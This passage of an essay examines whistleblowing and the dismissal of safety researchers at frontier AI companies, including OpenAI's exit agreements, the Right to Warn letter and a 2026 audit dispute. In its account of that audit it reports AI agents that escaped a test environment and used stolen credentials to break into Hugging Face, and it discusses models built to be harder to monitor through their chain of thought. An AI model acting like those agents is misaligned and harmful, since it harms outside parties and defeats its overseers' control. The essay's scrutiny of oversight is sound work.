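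Delaying an evaluator's findings may matter as much as redacting them. If an evaluator found three weeks before a launch that a test had been shortened, a one-month delay would keep the public from learning of it until after the model was on sale. OpenAI can only request a delay, and an evaluator may refuse, but one that wants to be invited back has a reason to agree.

METR's staff are in a weaker position than bank examiners. Bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot make them leave. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to let them in, and California's whistleblower laws do not cover outside evaluators.

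Even so, an embedded evaluator with access to a developer's test logs could compare them with the four weeks promised in the developer's framework, which no scorecard can do. The San Francisco engineer would not have to risk her career by taking the logs out of the building, and she could speak to someone on site who understands the tests and doesn't report to her manager. For that to work, the agreements would have to let employees talk to the evaluators in confidence and forbid the company to ask who had done so.

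## Disputes inside frontier AI companies, 2024 to 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's main technical contact at the company, and staff began to ask how freely they could talk to outside evaluators. Insiders at AI companies have gone public several times since 2024. Most of these disputes have revealed more about contracts and managers than about how a company built or tested a model.

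### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused to sign an exit agreement or later broke it. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported for Vox that the agreement banned them for life from criticising the company and forbade them to admit that the agreement existed. The equity each person could lose was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

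Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned that spring and refused to sign. He expected to lose shares that he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he could discuss the terms publicly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said that he had not known about the provision, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI was already changing its exit documents. The company then released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, unless it had also promised not to criticise them.

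Altman's point about the shares is weaker than it sounds, because a threat that worked would have silenced people without OpenAI taking their shares.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up any government whistleblower award and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Either term could violate the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding.

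Exposing the exit agreements removed one reason for former employees to stay silent about design choices. The exposure itself revealed no design choice, because the agreements were a decision about staff.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 thirteen people published the "Right to Warn" letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. In the text, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, they asked AI companies for four commitments:

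1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. Set up an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism by current and former staff, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

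The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. The signatories conceded that people should try an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, but they set no time limit. A company could reasonably ask for one, such as the three months in the European directive.

According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members. This met part of the second demand, but a company hotline does not reach a regulator or an independent organisation, and current staff may not trust it to keep them anonymous. OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy.

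Some readers had expected more alarming revelations. *The Open Letter*, a commentary from CASMI, a machine-intelligence safety centre at Northwestern University, called it disappointing that the former employees had written about non-disclosure agreements instead of bias, misinformation or loss of control. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the agreements themselves may have kept the signatories from saying more. That is plausible but hard to check from outside, because the letter would have looked much the same if its signatories had known of nothing worse.

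In his one specific claim about a release, Kokotajlo said some OpenAI employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed to the *New York Times* that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Of the public claims by OpenAI insiders in 2024, this comes closest to describing a hidden design choice. It concerned the release of a model, and outsiders could understand it without seeing any code.

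Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish, with a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If he was right, the public was also losing technical findings that it would normally learn from published research rather than from whistleblowers.

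### Earlier dismissals

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, for allegedly leaking confidential information. They could not establish what either man had leaked.

In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi relays Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal. Aschenbrenner had written a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against espionage, especially by China, were too weak, and he sent it to the board after a major security incident. He says human resources gave him an official warning for this, and that the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before dismissing him. By his account, the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three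 outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure.

Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI's protection of its secrets was too weak, and OpenAI accused him of failing to protect them himself. Both complaints could be justified. Outsiders learned that people inside OpenAI disagreed about its security, but not what the weaknesses were.

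In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she called "absolutely false". Nobody outside the company has seen enough evidence to say which account is right. Altman had announced the plan publicly months earlier, but her dismissal revealed internal opposition to it.

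Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week in February 2026. One researcher left OpenAI over its plans for advertising on ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate users. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a two-page letter whose warnings were much more general. People who resign this way usually explain what they fear a company might do, but seldom publish the test result or ranking rule that would let others check their claims.

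A lawsuit can reveal more information. In June 2026, an xAI engineer went to court in a dispute over the company's chatbot, Grok. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, but if a case gets far enough, a judge can order the company to hand over emails and test records. Many employment cases settle before that happens, which may compensate the employee without telling the public anything new.

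### The Hugging Face investigation

The October dismissals resulted from incidents at OpenAI that summer. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get information for a task.

OpenAI allowed the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine some of its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The two groups called their investigation "brief". In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that, according to the *New York Times*, the company had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week of the agents' operation. The letter also cited research suggesting that the operation was broader than OpenAI had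 acknowledged.

Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers by 1 October, two days after its president signed the White House Accord.

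### What OpenAI and the researchers say

OpenAI said in its first statement that an internal investigation had confirmed a breach of its rules and found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company has not named a document, a recipient or a date.

The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts on social media. They were told different things.

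| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
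| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident |

All three fired researchers deny being the source for The Information's 1 September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying he believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

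OpenAI rejects this. The company said the three had violated "clear policies" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the same memo, the leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which were to keep working with outside evaluators, keep models monitorable and protect open discussion (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

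OpenAI's position on METR is unclear. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But NPR paraphrased the company as saying that the misconduct "went beyond" work with an evaluator, which would presumably make that work part of the misconduct.

Both sides may be right about the policies. A company can have a clear rule against sharing confidential information without approval and still leave its staff unsure what counts as approval. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its procedures in real time because it had never handled an investigation like this one. Balesni understood that senior people supported his work with other companies, which is different from having written permission to share a particular document.

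Wang's account also complicates the simple story that OpenAI punished three people for talking to evaluators. She says the company gave a reason unrelated to evaluators, which she considers a pretext. But an employer that finds an employee reading an executive's email has a fair reason to investigate, even if the explanation turns out to be innocent.

Another explanation, though speculative, would fit much of the public record. OpenAI may have searched its staff's messages for the source of The Information's article, failed to prove who it was, and found other conduct that it considered a breach. This would account for the different reasons given to the three researchers, even if the company never set out to punish anyone for caring about safety. It would still be worrying, because a hunt for a leak would have ended the careers of people who may not have leaked anything.

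### The evidence that is missing

Much of this could be settled by the policy in force on the day of each alleged violation, the messages or files OpenAI objects to, and any approval the researchers had. METR knows what Korbak told it but declined to comment on the dismissals.

Employers often have legal reasons not to publish accusations against former staff, so OpenAI's public silence on the details proves little. It is harder to explain why the company would not give the details to the researchers themselves. Korbak says he received nothing in writing, and Balesni invited OpenAI to send its specific concerns directly to the three researchers, which would not have exposed any secrets to the public.

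The most critical account is *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a Fortune commentary by Koch, Amber Scorah and Alex Turner. The writers' backgrounds are relevant to how it is read, since Koch and Scorah campaign for AI whistleblowers and Turner is a former Google DeepMind researcher. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for doing so. The promise is on the record, but the claim about the firings depends on the fired researchers' account of what managers told them, which nobody else has confirmed.

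The commentary is stronger on OpenAI's slowness to disclose incidents. It points out that OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept quiet for weeks about at least one other incident, until outside investigators found it. This record also qualifies the argument in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about such incidents. When agents break into someone else's computers, the victim can disclose the break-in. A company has much more control over what the public learns about a failed test that affects no one outside the company.

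On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a model paused until independent oversight existed. By early December, neither OpenAI nor the researchers appear to have published more evidence about the dismissals.

One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, has not come true. In November the company named METR among its four embedded evaluators. Another of the four is Apollo Research, which Balesni helped to start. OpenAI evidently still wants evaluators inside the company, but only its remaining staff could say whether they feel free to talk to the evaluators.

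### What the dispute revealed about the models

The technical issue behind the letter is monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" to check whether a model is planning something it should not. If developers redesign a model so that more of its reasoning happens where nobody can read it, the model may become more capable but harder to supervise.

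Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni was trying to get rival companies to agree on limits, so that none would feel forced to build models that people could not monitor. Whether to build a model that people can monitor is a design choice with large consequences, but chatbot users would never notice it.

The dismissals revealed little about the design of GPT-6 Astra. Koch, Scorah and Turner note that OpenAI's white paper had already disclosed that the model was harder to monitor. The public learned from the letter that researchers had been trying to find out why, but not what they had found. Korbak and colleagues refer only to "supposed" new architectures when they mention The Information's article. The researchers attacked the company's conduct without revealing its technical secrets, which is to their credit but left outsiders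 unable to judge the design.

### The position of an evaluator's contact

Someone in Korbak's job has to satisfy both an employer that wants to limit what information leaves the company and an evaluator that needs context to understand what it receives. For example, an evaluator with logs from one week might ask whether the agents behaved the same way the week before. If the contact says yes, he reveals information outside the agreed data. If he declines to answer, the evaluator may publish a report that makes a long-running problem look brief. No one has reported such an exchange, but any investigation with a narrow scope will raise similar questions.

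California law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but METR is in neither group. An employee would therefore be much safer telling the Attorney General about a broken safety promise than telling METR, although METR would be more likely to understand the problem.

The cross-company work raised an even harder problem. Rivals can't agree to avoid an architecture unless they know roughly what it is, but a detailed description could reveal what one of them plans to build. Balesni says he removed sensitive details, which is a sensible precaution, but an employee may not know which details a competitor would find valuable. A company can reasonably want a second person to check the document before it goes out.

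### Why retaliation is hard to prove

A company can retaliate against someone who did break a rule. Suppose 60 of an AI developer's 100 safety researchers have shared something with an outside expert without formal approval. Ten of the 100 are outspoken critics of management, and six of those ten broke the rule. The company searches only the critics' messages and dismisses the six.

A judge who reviewed those six files would find six real violations. To see the unfairness, the judge would also need to know about the other 54 rule-breakers, who kept their jobs because nobody had investigated them. If the company had searched everyone's messages and dismissed all 60, the six critics would still have lost their jobs, but not because of their criticism. An outsider can't tell these two cases apart without knowing whom the company investigated and why, and the company holds those records.

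Vague rules make this worse because more people will have technically broken one. They also make it easier for an honest manager to believe that a troublesome employee is the worst offender.

Timing is weak evidence too. When an accountant complains about fraud for the first time in ten years and loses her job a week later, the timing looks suspicious. But a safety researcher may raise concerns every month as part of the job, so almost any dismissal will come soon after one. The October dismissals followed Altman's promise to evaluators, the White House Accord, the article in The Information and the METR report, all within about five weeks, so any of the four could be presented as the cause.

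California law shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which helps when evidence is scarce, but only if the employee made a report the law protects. It may not help an employee punished for talking to an evaluator without approval.

Good technical evidence makes an insider's warning less dependent on the insider's reputation. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, used data to show faults in an AI tool. Other people can check data like that without taking sides in the employee's quarrel with management. In the OpenAI disputes, by contrast, outsiders have mostly had to decide which side to believe.

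### Protecting secrets without banning criticism

AI companies have good reasons for confidentiality. Stolen weights or a description of an unpatched security flaw could help an attacker, and a rival could copy an expensive training method from a few pages of notes. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in probably involved some of this material, as well as information about the victim. A company would be careless to let any researcher decide alone what to share, and safety researchers like Aschenbrenner would object.

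These reasons don't justify every restriction on speech. They are strong reasons to keep weights and architectures secret, much weaker reasons to hide that a test took one week instead of four, and almost irrelevant to a former employee's opinion that managers are reckless. They also weaken with time, because most technical secrets in AI lose their value within a few years as rivals catch up or methods change. A lifetime ban on criticism keeps protecting the company's reputation long after that. In November 2026 Google DeepMind staff challenged such lifetime limits, a kind of term OpenAI had dropped two years earlier.

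Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A useful procedure would list the evaluators whom staff may contact, the material that always needs approval, and a person who must answer requests within a day or two. It would also require a record of each approval, which would protect careful employees from later accusations and help the company prove a real breach. For the procedure to work when the company itself is being investigated, the person who gives approval should not report to the managers under investigation. If the company dismissed someone under such a procedure, it could also tell them in writing which rule they had broken, without revealing anything to the public.
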